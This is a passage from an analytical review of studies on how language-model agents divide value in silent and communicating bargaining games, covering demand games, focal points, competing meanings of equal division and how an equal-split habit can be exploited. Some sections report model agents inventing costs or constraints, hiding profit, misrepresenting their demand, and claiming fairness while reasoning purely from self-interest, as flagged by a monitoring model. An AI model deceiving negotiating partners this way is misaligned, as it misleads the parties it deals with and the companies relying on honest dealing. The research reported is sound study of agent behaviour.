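Affonso also found that some developers' models resembled one another more than others' did in the words they used to explain their choices across 38 games. Anthropic's models used similar vocabulary and mentioned fairness two to three times as often as other developers' models. OpenAI's smaller models had less in common. GPT-4o Mini's explanations were closer to those of some Anthropic and Google models than to those of GPT-5 Nano. When the Anthropic models were excluded, two models from the same developer were no closer in vocabulary than two from different developers.

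Neither Potter and colleagues nor Affonso told models when they were facing copies of themselves, so any advantage that copies had did not depend on being told. Za, Panos and Cuhel studied how knowing this affects models, using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. The models' response to a copy depended on whether the partner's choices were likely to match their own. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as they did with a copy.

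If the same holds in the demand game, a model can settle on half with a partner that isn't a copy of itself, as long as it expects that partner to name the same number. The symmetry argument then leads to 50.

### How much models from seven developers asked for

Affonso's version of the demand game used 100 tokens, and most games in the study lasted ten rounds. The players saw all earlier choices and payoffs but not each other's explanations. The main measure was the average share a model demanded.

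Anthropic's models asked for between 32% and 41% of the total on average. Affonso reports that OpenAI's newest models asked for more, but gives no range. When the 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, they asked for between 32% and 51% on average.

The table shows what two players would lose if they repeated demands from these ranges in every round.

| Demands out of 100 | Total demanded | Tokens nobody receives |
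|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 64 | 36 |
| 41 and 41 | 82 | 18 |
| 32 and 51 | 83 | 17 |
| 41 and 51 | 92 | 8 |
| 51 and 51 | 102 | 100 |

Two players who always ask for 41 out of 100 would get a perfect score if you only counted how often their demands fit together, but they leave 18% of the money unclaimed. They agree because both are cautious, asking for little enough to leave room for almost any reasonable partner.

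Real players can vary their demands, so an average of 41 doesn't guarantee that every pair of demands fits. A model that asks for 60 half the time and 22 the other half also averages 41. Two such models, choosing independently, would clash in a quarter of rounds and together collect only 52 tokens per round on average.

Varying the demands can't reduce the loss below 18 tokens, though. If two players each ask for 41 on average, their combined demand averages 82, and they can't collect more than they ask for.

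Asking for 41 succeeds if the partner asks for 59 or less, whereas asking for 50 fails if the partner asks for more than 50. Suppose a fraction *p* of partners ask for 59 and the rest ask for 50. A player who asks for 50 earns 50(1 − *p*) on average, while a player who asks for 41 always earns 41, so asking for 41 earns more on average only if *p* is above 18%.

Judging by the averages in Affonso's games between models, partners who ask for that much are probably too rare to justify the caution. But averages can hide some high demands, and the cautious player may have no way of knowing how rare they are.

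### Caution, generosity or adjustment

Affonso's ultimatum games may help explain why Anthropic's models asked for so little. As proposers, these models offered the other player between 40% and 50%, much as people do, and so kept between 50% and 60%. OpenAI's newest models offered less. Affonso doesn't give ranges for the remaining developers.

Anthropic's models asked for at most 41% in the demand game but kept at least half in the ultimatum game. This suggests that their low demands come from caution more than generosity, because models that preferred to give others the larger share would be expected to do so in both games. Proposing an equal split is fairly safe in the ultimatum game, but in the demand game a player can't be sure that even a modest demand will fit alongside the other player's.

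A model's average demand could also be low because it adjusts to a partner that won't lower its own demand, not because it is timid. Suppose a model asks for 50 in the first round, sees its partner ask for 65, and asks for 35 in the remaining nine rounds. Its average demand is 36.5, well within the Anthropic range. The model can get no more than 35 from that partner, and the pair wastes nothing after the first round.

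This possibility applies especially to Anthropic's four frontier models, which played only against programs with fixed strategies. The models' low averages may partly reflect what those programs asked for. The table's losses for two players asking for 41 are therefore calculated for a case Affonso didn't test, in which these models make the same demands against each other.

Affonso also argues that how hard a model bargains has little to do with how cooperative it is, because demands in games between models stayed between 32% and 51% whatever the models' cooperation rates. If so, a model's record in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to what it will ask for.

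The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The most cooperative models in the study, with rates of around 70%, were the Anthropic frontier models that never played another model. The models that did play other models had cooperation rates of at most 57%. Across developers, though, cooperating more does seem to be connected with asking for less, since Anthropic's models cooperated the most and asked for less than OpenAI's newest models.

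### How models changed between generations

A purchasing agent's behaviour could change when its developer replaces the underlying model. Affonso doesn't track demands across model generations, but does report large changes in how often models cooperated across ten other games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each row of the table compares models tested in the same way.

| Developer and product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
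|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

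Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google, but this holds only for their cheaper models. OpenAI's larger models became less cooperative and then mostly recovered, while Google's Pro model became less cooperative in its latest version. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models hardly changed, though the table covers only one update for each.

Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time, which Affonso takes as a sign that more capable models cooperate more. But the Haiku models also played against other language models, whereas Sonnet and Opus faced only fixed strategies, so some of the 30-point difference may be due to the difference in opponents.

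A model that cooperates less does not necessarily ask for more than half. A selfish player does best by defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in the demand game it does best by asking for 50 if it expects its partner to do the same. GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated, could therefore in principle be an excellent partner for dividing money.

The incentive to cooperate also lasts longer in the demand game. In the other game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. In the demand game, a player who expects its partner to demand 50 has no such reason to change its own demand in the last round.

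One of Affonso's ten cooperation games closely resembles the demand game. Players share a resource of 100 units and can each take up to 50, but if they take more than 70 in total, everyone gets nothing. Two players who each take half of the stated 100 would lose everything, and the largest equal amounts that work are 35 each. Results from this game alone could therefore test whether models split the stated total out of habit or reason from the total the rules allow, but the published cooperation rates combine it with the other nine games.

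### Why the first round matters most

Only the first round is strictly tacit in either experiment.

Averages over a whole game can hide first-round behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round of Affonso's cooperation games, but in only 71% of second rounds, after it had seen what its opponent did. From then on, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Its overall rate of 71.5% reflects its opponents' behavior as much as its own starting point.

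The same could be true of demands. One model might always start by asking for 50 and then ask for less, averaging 41, while another might ask for 41 throughout. In a single round without communication, two copies of the first model would split the whole amount evenly, while two copies of the second would leave 18% unclaimed.

Potter and colleagues have released their data, and so has Affonso, whose data include the choices in each round. Someone could use the first-round demands to calculate all three measures for copies of the same model, for models from the same developer and for models from different developers. They could also use the data to test whether representational similarity predicts first-round earnings.

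The data will be less useful for Affonso's frontier models, which each made only a handful of first-round demands, none of them to another frontier model. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story and the goals in the prompt but didn't do so at scale. A real purchasing agent would have instructions from its company, and being told to get the best possible price could easily change its first demand.

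## When equal division has more than one meaning or wastes value

In the demand games that researchers gave to language models, the players knew little beyond the total and each other's past demands. A real purchasing agent will usually know more, such as what its company could save without the deal. Two agents that both want an equal split can then disagree because they are equalising different quantities.

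### Equal in what?

Suppose a bakery and a hotel can save 100 dollars by placing a joint order. Without a deal, the bakery can save 20 dollars by ordering alone, while the hotel saves nothing. The bakery's savings target is 50 dollars and the hotel's is 75.

An equal split of the money gives each company 50 dollars. To split the gain equally, the agents set aside the 20 dollars that the bakery could save without the deal and halve the 80 dollars that the deal adds, so the bakery gets 60 dollars and the hotel gets 40. To make the companies equally satisfied, the agents need a measure of satisfaction. If they use the fraction of its target that each company meets, the bakery gets 40 dollars and the hotel gets 60, and both meet 80% of their targets.

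The table shows what the two demands add up to when each agent follows its own idea of equality.

| | Hotel equalises money (asks for 50) | Hotel equalises gain (asks for 40) | Hotel equalises satisfaction (asks for 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery equalises money (asks for 50) | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Bakery equalises gain (asks for 60) | 110 | 100 | 120 |
| Bakery equalises satisfaction (asks for 40) | 90 | 80 | 100 |

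The agents collect the whole sum only when they equalise the same thing. In three of the nine cases they leave 10 or 20 dollars unclaimed, and in another three they clash. If each agent chose what to equalise at random, the companies would together save about 69 dollars on average, including the 20 dollars that only the bakery saves after a clash.

These clashes don't require greed. The bakery's agent can reasonably argue that its company gives up 20 dollars by joining, and the hotel's agent can reasonably argue that the saving is 100 dollars and there are two companies. (An agent could also choose whichever meaning pays it most, but that is a different problem.)

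Satisfaction is the hardest of the three to use, because it has no natural unit. Economists describe a person's preferences with numbers called utilities. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) explains that the zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary. Doubling all of one player's utilities changes none of that player's choices, so "equal utility" means nothing until someone picks a scale, such as the savings targets above. Nash's bargaining theory avoids the problem by requiring the predicted agreement to stay the same when one player's scale changes.

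### Lottery tickets for unequal prizes

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tested this requirement in 1979. Pairs of players divided 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. The players sat at separate terminals and could exchange typed messages. If they didn't agree on a division, neither won anything.

An equal split of the tickets gives each player a 50% chance of winning, worth an average of about $0.63 to one and $1.88 to the other. For both to average about $0.94, the player with the smaller prize needs 75 tickets. Nash's theory predicts 50 tickets each, because changing a player's prize only rescales that player's utility.

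The table shows how many more tickets the player with the smaller prize received, on average. When the prizes are equal, it shows the gap in tickets between the two players.

| Prizes | Players knew both prizes | Players knew only their own |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |

A gap of 34.6 is a split of about 67 tickets to 33, which falls between equal tickets and equal money. Players who knew only their own prize stayed close to equal tickets. The samples were small (eleven pairs in one group and eight in the other), but the difference is large.

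Knowing both prizes also made agreements less predictable. The standard deviation of the gap was 19.3 tickets when players knew both prizes and 4.6 when they didn't. A silent player has to predict what the partner will ask for, so extra information could make coordination harder by adding a second reasonable way to split.

Roth and Malouf then replaced the tickets with chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents each to the other. When both players knew both values, 37 of the 41 agreements that wasted nothing fell at or between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. On average, they were about halfway between the two. When players knew only the value of their own chips, they divided the chips about equally.

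Most pairs agreed on 50 chips each even in games where each chip for one player used up as much of the total as two chips for the other. Nash's theory predicts 75 chips against 37.5 in those games. The players had no way to compare money, so they chose equal numbers of chips.

People don't equalise every number they can see, however. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe a 1981 experiment in which each player knew how many chips were in the other's prize but not what those chips were worth. The players ignored the chips and divided the lottery tickets about equally. (Isoni and colleagues summarise this experiment differently and report a tendency to equalise expected chips, but Roth was one of the experimenters.)

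### Who knows about the difference

In these experiments, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separately varied what each player knew. One player could win 20 dollars and the other 5 dollars. Their average winnings would be equal, at 4 dollars each, if the 5-dollar player got 80 tickets.

Agreements depended mainly on whether the 5-dollar player knew both prizes. According to Isoni and colleagues, players tended towards 50 tickets each when the 5-dollar player didn't know both prizes, and towards equal winnings when they did. This makes sense, because the 5-dollar player gains from comparing money, while a 20-dollar player who knows both prizes has little reason to bring them up.

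Roth and Murnighan also varied whether the players' knowledge was common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Players more often failed to agree when it was not common knowledge.

Suppose the same players have to name their shares silently. A 5-dollar player who knows both prizes and equalises money asks for 80 tickets. A 20-dollar player who knows only one prize and equalises tickets asks for 50. The total is 130, so both get nothing, although each has asked for an equal share by the best measure available.

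The better-informed player could avoid this by asking for 50, but only after realising that the partner can't compare the prizes. The most useful meaning of equality for a silent agent is therefore the one its partner is likely to use, which may not be the one the agent considers fairest.

Players can agree on a division much more easily when they can talk. In the chip experiment, where they could, players failed to agree in only 7 of 184 games, and pairs who knew both values often compromised. Without talking, players can compromise only if both guess the same division, and those who knew both prizes could reasonably aim for 50 tickets each, a 75–25 split, or something in between.

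Past experience can help bargainers choose a division. Roth and Schoumaker imagine a man whose previous partners have all let him take 80% of the money. If you and he must now write down your final demands separately, asking for more than 20% is risky, however fair you think half would be. Their experiment found that different expectations could sustain different agreements in the same bargaining situation. The bakery and the hotel might keep splitting their gain equally because they did so last year.

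### When every option favours someone

When every workable outcome pays one player more, the cues that help people coordinate become much weaker, even if the difference is tiny.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) also tested larger payoff differences in the earlier X-or-Y matching game, where each option pays a different player more. The table gives their results as Isoni and colleagues report them.

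| Payoffs when the players match | Players choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

In all three unequal games, players matched less than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed coins. The two percentages in each row show why, assuming equal numbers of players in each role. In the 5.10-dollar game, only about a quarter of the players who would earn the extra 10 cents from X chose it, compared with about three-quarters of their partners. Most players therefore chose the option that paid the other person more, so partners usually picked different options.

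With a difference of 1 or 5 dollars, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more rather than the one that paid the other player more, so their choices clashed.

Greed is a poor explanation for the first kind of failure, since ten cents is hardly worth fighting over. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, suggest that unequal payoffs distract people from a cue they would otherwise use. They compare the situation to a puzzle in which two players must mark the same one of 20 wooden blocks. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow, and one of the yellow blocks has a wavy grain. The colours are obvious but don't single out one block, so the players need to both notice the wavy grain to use it as a cue.

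To test this idea, they compared individuals with groups of two. In one game, players had to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and two white ones. Groups did better than individuals when the payoffs were equal or nearly equal, but not when the conflict of interest was larger. In another game, the unique option was hard to spot. People who found it also coordinated better in other games, as long as the conflict was small.

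This fits the distraction explanation, since people who are good at finding an obscure cue should be less easily distracted from it. It also suggests that the cue still has some effect when little is at stake. When the conflict is large, people seem to want to coordinate only on the outcome they prefer.

However, a strong enough cue can overcome a large conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which two players could earn 600 and 200 points, or the reverse. The players reached the outcome that favoured the first player in 19% of cases. This rose to 62% when the first player chose before the second, even though the second player couldn't see the choice. In a separate variant, where the first player could send a non-binding message about which option to expect, it rose to 96%.

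A player who moves first without being seen gains no power over the partner, so the order seems to have worked as a cue about who should get more. Software agents often act in sequence too, and both sides may have a record of the order. If equal division is impossible, that record could help them choose between two unequal outcomes.

### When half is unavailable or throws something away

Suppose the supplier offers the bakery and the hotel five free deliveries instead of money. They can't split the deliveries equally without wasting one. If both ask for two, one delivery goes unused, and if both ask for three, neither gets any.

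Both agents asking for two isn't stable, because an agent that expects its partner to ask for two does better by asking for three. Each agent could instead ask for three at random a third of the time and for two otherwise. A request for three then succeeds two-thirds of the time and averages two deliveries, the same as asking for two. The agents use all five deliveries in 4/9 of cases, waste one in another 4/9 and get nothing in the remaining 1/9. On average they receive four deliveries between them, the same as if both always asked for two.

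Other features of the options may matter more in such cases. *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2017) studied whether bargainers favour an intermediate option, or one that is clearly better than another. The data suggest that both effects are more likely when no possible agreement gives equal payoffs.

An equal outcome can also be wasteful. In one lottery game that Roth and Malouf report, one player could receive up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither limit depended on what the other received. Equality required the first player to give up 30 tickets, which benefited nobody. The players could talk, and 17 of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30, while one pair chose 30 each.

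Players who could not communicate found a similar choice harder. Isoni and colleagues review an experiment in which two people had to choose the same option from a pair. The equal option paid each player 6, while the unequal option paid 7 to one player and 6 to the other. In both roles, 60% of players chose the unequal option and 40% chose the equal one. Two random players would therefore match only 52% of the time, although neither would earn less by agreeing on the unequal option than by agreeing on the equal one.

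### Goods that the agents value differently

Equal division can waste much more when there are several goods. Suppose the supplier offers ten morning and ten evening deliveries. A morning delivery is worth 8 dollars to the bakery and 2 to the hotel, and these values are reversed for an evening delivery.

If the bakery and the hotel split both goods equally, each gets 5 × 8 + 5 × 2 = 50 dollars in value. If the bakery takes all the morning deliveries and the hotel takes all the evening ones, each gets 80 dollars, which is 30 more than under the equal split.

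Two agents that don't communicate can still end up halving each good when another split would be better for both. Suppose both get nothing if their combined requests exceed ten deliveries of either kind. If the bakery's agent asks for all the morning deliveries while the hotel's agent asks for half of everything, both get nothing. Each agent gets 80 if both ask for only the good they value more, and 50 if both ask for half of everything. Asking for only the preferred good is therefore worth the risk only if the agent thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its partner will do the same, since 80 × 0.385 is about the same as 50 × 0.615. An agent that knows only its own values may have no reason to think the chance is that high.

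The trade in this example is equal only because of the numbers chosen. If an evening delivery were worth only 5 dollars to the hotel, the trade would be worth 80 dollars to the bakery and 50 to the hotel. The bakery could then pay the hotel 15 dollars, leaving each with 65. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* points out that limits on such payments can force bargainers to choose between equal earnings and the largest total.

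Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022) found in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* that bargainers could often trade the efficient set of issues despite limited information, but that this depended on being able to make deals over several issues at once. Halving each good separately rules out such deals.

### What models did when they could talk

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave language models a problem of this kind. Two agents shared a supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each had a budget and three private projects that needed different resources. Each agent could send the other up to five messages before choosing what to buy. If they asked for more of any resource between them than there was, both scored nothing that round.

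The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, none of them a current flagship. Every pairing, including each model with a copy of itself, played four-round games, for a total of 2,880 rounds. Before these games, each model had shown it could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information.

Both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The table shows the rates by model.

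| Model | Rounds with an equal split | Rounds with an equal split and a suboptimal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.7% |

In one of the games, an equal split wastes resources. The first agent earns 9 points for every three stones. The second earns 9 points for three stones and one piece of wood, or 4 points for two stones. If they split the ten stones equally, the first agent can use only three of its five and earns 9 points, while the second earns 13. If the second agent takes six stones instead, it earns 18 points and the first agent still earns 9.

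Yao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shortcut: agents settle for what looks fair instead of finding out what each one needs. That probably happened in some rounds, but the 48.8% figure is weak evidence that equal splits did much harm. In the published results, averaged over all pairings and levels of conflict, agents missed the best joint score in about 48% of rounds, including the 15.7% in which they asked for too much. If the 48.8% also includes such rounds, equal splits did no worse than other choices. If it excludes them, the right comparison is about 32%, and equal splits did worse.

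The split with the highest joint score can also be very unequal. In the game with the stones, the maximum is 29 points, but one agent gets 27 and the other gets 2. The split that gives them 9 and 18 counts as suboptimal, even though an agent trying to maximise its own score might well prefer it to getting only 2.

Agents can make such unequal results fair by taking turns, but these models rarely did. When they replayed the same game, the higher-scoring agent switched from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and it switched every round in only 2.2% of games.

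Pairs of different models also did better than copies in the most competitive games. Claude and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best joint score, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. This may be because copies tend to try to take the same things, whereas these games reward players for taking different ones.

To test whether missing information caused the equal splits, the researchers showed both agents all the projects before they talked, using GPT-5 mini and Qwen. Equal splits with a suboptimal outcome fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, and the average score rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. But the agents found the best joint plan no more often, and were more likely to repeat an early plan that could have been better. Reducing wasteful equal splits therefore didn't solve most of their coordination problem.

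### Agreements that are neither efficient nor even

Newer models show a related weakness when they negotiate contracts. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which models buy and sell things like phones, meals and apartment rentals. They must agree on a price and on other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease.

The price only moves money between the two sides, so the other terms determine how much value there is to share. Suppose faster delivery is worth 30 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 10. A contract without it wastes 20 dollars, even if the price is halfway between what the two sides wanted.

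The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ran out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks. But their agreements left an average of between 33% and 43% of the possible joint gain unused.

At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both efficient and fair. The fairness test was lenient. It required the buyer's and seller's shares of the maximum gain to have a product of at least 0.20, so a contract that captured all the value could pass with a split of about 72% to 28%.

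Efficient agreements were also often unfair. Claude reached nearly the maximum joint gain in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both this efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%.

These results show that models can easily reach agreement without finding the trades that would benefit both sides, and that a default of equal division isn't strong enough to keep their contracts even. They don't show that the models relied on equal splits, because Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the models proposed them.

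### The same problem without messages

Yao and colleagues also ran their resource game without messages, using copies of each model. The table compares the most competitive games with those in which both agents could earn their individual maximum.

| | Rounds without excess demand | Share of the best joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Most competitive, with messages | 69.5% | 63.2% |
| Most competitive, silent | 21.8% | 18.0% |
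| Fully compatible, with messages | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| Fully compatible, silent | 61.5% | 56.8% |

They don't report how often agents asked for equal quantities when silent, so we can't assume the 12.5% figure applies to silent agents. The supply was ten units each of two resources and six of the third, so the agents could not have exceeded it if both had asked for no more than five, five and three. But their requests did exceed it in 78% of the silent competitive rounds, so at least one agent in each of those rounds asked for more than half of some resource.

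These agents would often have done better if they had split resources equally more often. In the game with the stones, an equal split earns 22 of 29 possible points, or 76%, while agents that couldn't communicate averaged 18% across the competitive games. That is only one game, and halving does worse when a project needs more than half of a resource. Still, an equal split may be the best option for agents that can't discuss their needs, even if it seems lazy for agents that can.

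Agents that can't exchange messages might avoid the most wasteful equal splits if they could see each other's projects, though nobody tested this. Seeing the projects could also leave them with several good plans and no way to agree on one. In the game with the stones, they could see that 5–5 is wasteful, but each would still have to guess who should take the larger share.

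## How a preference for equal splits can be exploited, and defences against it

A partner can't exploit an agent that always asks for 50 in the 100-dollar game, because the best reply to 50 is 50. The partner could hurt the agent by asking for 51, but only by giving up its own 50 dollars.

An agent that predictably asks for 36 dollars, about the middle of the range that Affonso reports for Anthropic's models, is easier to exploit. Its partner does best by asking for 64. The agent still gets its 36 dollars, so at first the partner only collects money that nobody would have received. But once partners have learned to ask for 64, the agent can't raise its demand to 50 without a clash.

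The partner has to be fairly sure of its prediction. If the agent asks for 36 with probability *q* and for 50 otherwise, the partner earns 64*q* on average by asking for 64 and a certain 50 by asking for 50, so asking for 64 is better only if *q* is above 78%.

An agent is therefore exploitable because it asks for too little or gives way, not because it prefers equal splits. An agent that always asked for 60 would be just as hard to exploit and would limit its partner to 40, but it would get nothing when paired with a copy of itself. Half is the largest fixed demand that two copies can both make and both receive.

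### Giving way after a clash

Over several rounds, an agent can start at half and still do badly if it adjusts too readily. Suppose it asks for 50 in the first round and in each later round asks for whatever its partner's previous demand would leave. The table shows what happens over ten rounds if the partner never changes its demand.

| Partner always asks for | Partner's total | Agent's total |
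|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 60 | 540 | 360 |
| 70 | 630 | 270 |
| 90 | 810 | 90 |

Greedy demands are profitable because the agent always makes the best available reply to the partner's previous demand. The partner loses the first round but profits from every later one. A demand of 60 takes at least seven rounds to beat an equal split, while a demand of 90 takes only three.

Refusing to move would remove the partner's reward for greed. But the agent would lose its entire share in every round where the partner persisted, so it needs some idea of how common such partners are.

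### Stubborn partners

Suppose a fraction *p* of partners always ask for 50 and the rest always ask for 60. An agent that asks for 50 earns 50*p* on average, since it collects only from partners who also ask for 50. An agent that asks for 40 earns 40 every time. Asking for 50 is better only if *p* is above 0.8.

The threshold depends on how greedy the stubborn partners are.

| Stubborn partners ask for | Safe demand | Half earns more if the share of partners asking for half is above |
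|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 98% |
| 60 | 40 | 80% |
| 70 | 30 | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 20% |

Slightly greedy partners are more likely than very greedy ones to move an agent away from the equal split, because accommodating them requires only a small concession. Hardly anyone would lower their demand from half to 10% to be safe against a partner who wants 90%.

Accommodating them can make high demands profitable, though. If a fraction *a* of agents ask for 40 and the rest ask for 50, a partner that asks for 60 earns 60*a* on average, which is more than the 50 it would get by asking for 50 once *a* is above 5/6. If partners meet everyone at random, a few cautious agents aren't enough to make asking for 60 worthwhile. But if partners can recognise the cautious agents, perhaps because they all run on the same developer's model, they can ask for 60 only when they meet one.

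A company with one purchasing agent can reasonably choose the demand that earns the most against the partners it meets. A developer whose model bargains for thousands of companies also has to consider how its choice affects what partners will ask for next.

### Choosing what counts as the sum

A partner in the silent game can only name a number, but when agents exchange messages, the partner can also try to change what they are dividing.

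Suppose the hotel's agent in the earlier example tells the bakery's agent that handling the joint order will cost the hotel 20 dollars. It proposes to set this aside and split the remaining 80 dollars equally. If the cost is real, this is reasonable. If the cost is invented, the hotel gets 60 dollars and the bakery 40, so each invented dollar shifts 50 cents from the bakery to the hotel, even though the bakery's agent has followed its rule of equal division.

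The last section's honest disagreements about what to equalise offer another opening, since an agent can argue for whichever measure happens to favour it.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied negotiations in which only one side knows how much there is to share. For up to ten rounds, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing an order quantity and a total payment, with a message attached to each offer. The buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The largest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, which newer models have since surpassed.

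The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare each message with the private reasoning behind it. It flagged 14.1% of 13,023 turns for hiding profit and 9.4% for inventing a constraint. Buyers who expected high demand posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers almost never did the reverse.

Pretending to have low demand can lose the buyer money if the agents really do split equally. In this game, each unit costs the seller 30 dollars to make and the buyer can resell it for 60. If demand follows a normal distribution, the best order for a high-demand buyer creates a joint profit of about 2,160 dollars, or 1,080 each. To pass as a low-demand buyer, it has to order only 40 units. The joint profit then appears to be about 960 dollars, so the seller accepts 480. The actual joint profit is 1,200 dollars, which leaves the buyer with 720,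 less than the 1,080 it would have got by telling the truth.

An invented handling cost has no such drawback, because the agent can claim it without changing the order. An equal-split rule is therefore easiest to exploit when a partner can reduce the apparent total without losing anything, so an agent following the rule should ask for evidence of costs before deducting them.

### Extreme opening demands

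Splitting the difference between two opening demands produces an equal division only if the demands are equal. If one agent asks for 50 out of 100 and the other asks for 90, the second agent's demand leaves 10 for the first. Halfway between 10 and 50 is 30, so the agent that opened with a fair demand gets 30 and its partner gets 70. If both had opened at 90, each would have received 50.

An anchor is an opening number that pulls the final agreement towards itself. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring in negotiations over a car. A buyer agent and a seller agent exchanged messages to settle ten terms, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

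In 123 trials where the agents negotiated over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price. This fits the idea that the agents started from the opening number and adjusted it a little, without working out which trades would benefit them.

However, the agents chose their own opening prices. An agent that opens high may also bargain harder later, so the relationship doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one. Assigning the same agents random opening prices would show whether it did.

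In Liang and Xu's games between different developers' models, aggressive first offers may have helped Gemini 3 Pro get more than half of the gains against GPT-5.2. Gemini typically claimed 82% to 92% of the gains in its first offer, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. Gemini ended up with 54.3% of the gains as the buyer and 57% as the seller, for an average split of about 56 to 44.

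When Gemini bargained with a copy of itself, the split was close to even, with 53.9% going to the buyer. You would expect this if the two copies' extreme opening offers offset each other. GPT-5.2 may have lost about six points because it favoured fairness, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

Opening offers have much less influence on an agent that calculates its demand from the total. If the agent knows that 100 dollars are available and wants half, a partner's opening demand of 90 gives it no reason to settle for 30. Agents should base concessions on what they know about the gains, not on the midpoint of two opening offers.

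### Saying "fair" and thinking "mine"

In the supply-chain games, the most common mismatch between message and private reasoning was that an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning purely from self-interest. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged this in 56.5% of turns.

Liang and Xu call these labels exploratory, since nobody checked them against human judgements. A mismatch also isn't always deceptive. An agent working for a company may propose half because it expects the other side to accept, and truthfully describe the proposal as fair. The classifier would flag this turn even though nobody lost anything.

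If fairness claims were the main way models exploited their partners, the models that made them most often should leave their partners with the least. The table compares each model's mismatch rate with the buyer's share when the model played a copy of itself.

| Developer | Buyer turns with a mismatch | Seller turns with a mismatch | Buyer's average share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.1% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
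| Google | 63.2% | 72.5% | 49.9% |
| Alibaba | 59.4% | 50.8% | 70.3% |

Google's models had the highest mismatch rates and the most even splits. This doesn't show that false appeals to fairness are harmless, because false appeals on both sides could have cancelled out.

Liang and Xu ran a better test by removing messages from the experiment and allowing only numerical offers. Models from different developers still divided the gains in characteristically different ways. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in the buyer's share. GPT-5-mini changed most noticeably, with buyers getting 51.3% instead of 41.9%. Messages can therefore affect the split for some models, but they can't explain most of the inequality.

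Whatever the agents said, their agreements were more equal than theory predicts. When the buyer had much more to lose from delay, theory predicted that it would get about 13% of the gains, but buyers got 40.2%. When the seller had more to lose, theory predicted about 91% for the buyer, but buyers got 70.9%. A pull towards the middle shifts gains from the side with the stronger position to the side with the weaker one, so a company with a strong position might well regard it as a fault in its agent.

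### Stronger agents and weaker ones

More capable agents might be better at exploiting a preference for equal splits. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 games with several rounds of negotiation. The agents allocated items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. More capable models created more value together, but stronger agents also extracted more from weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models.

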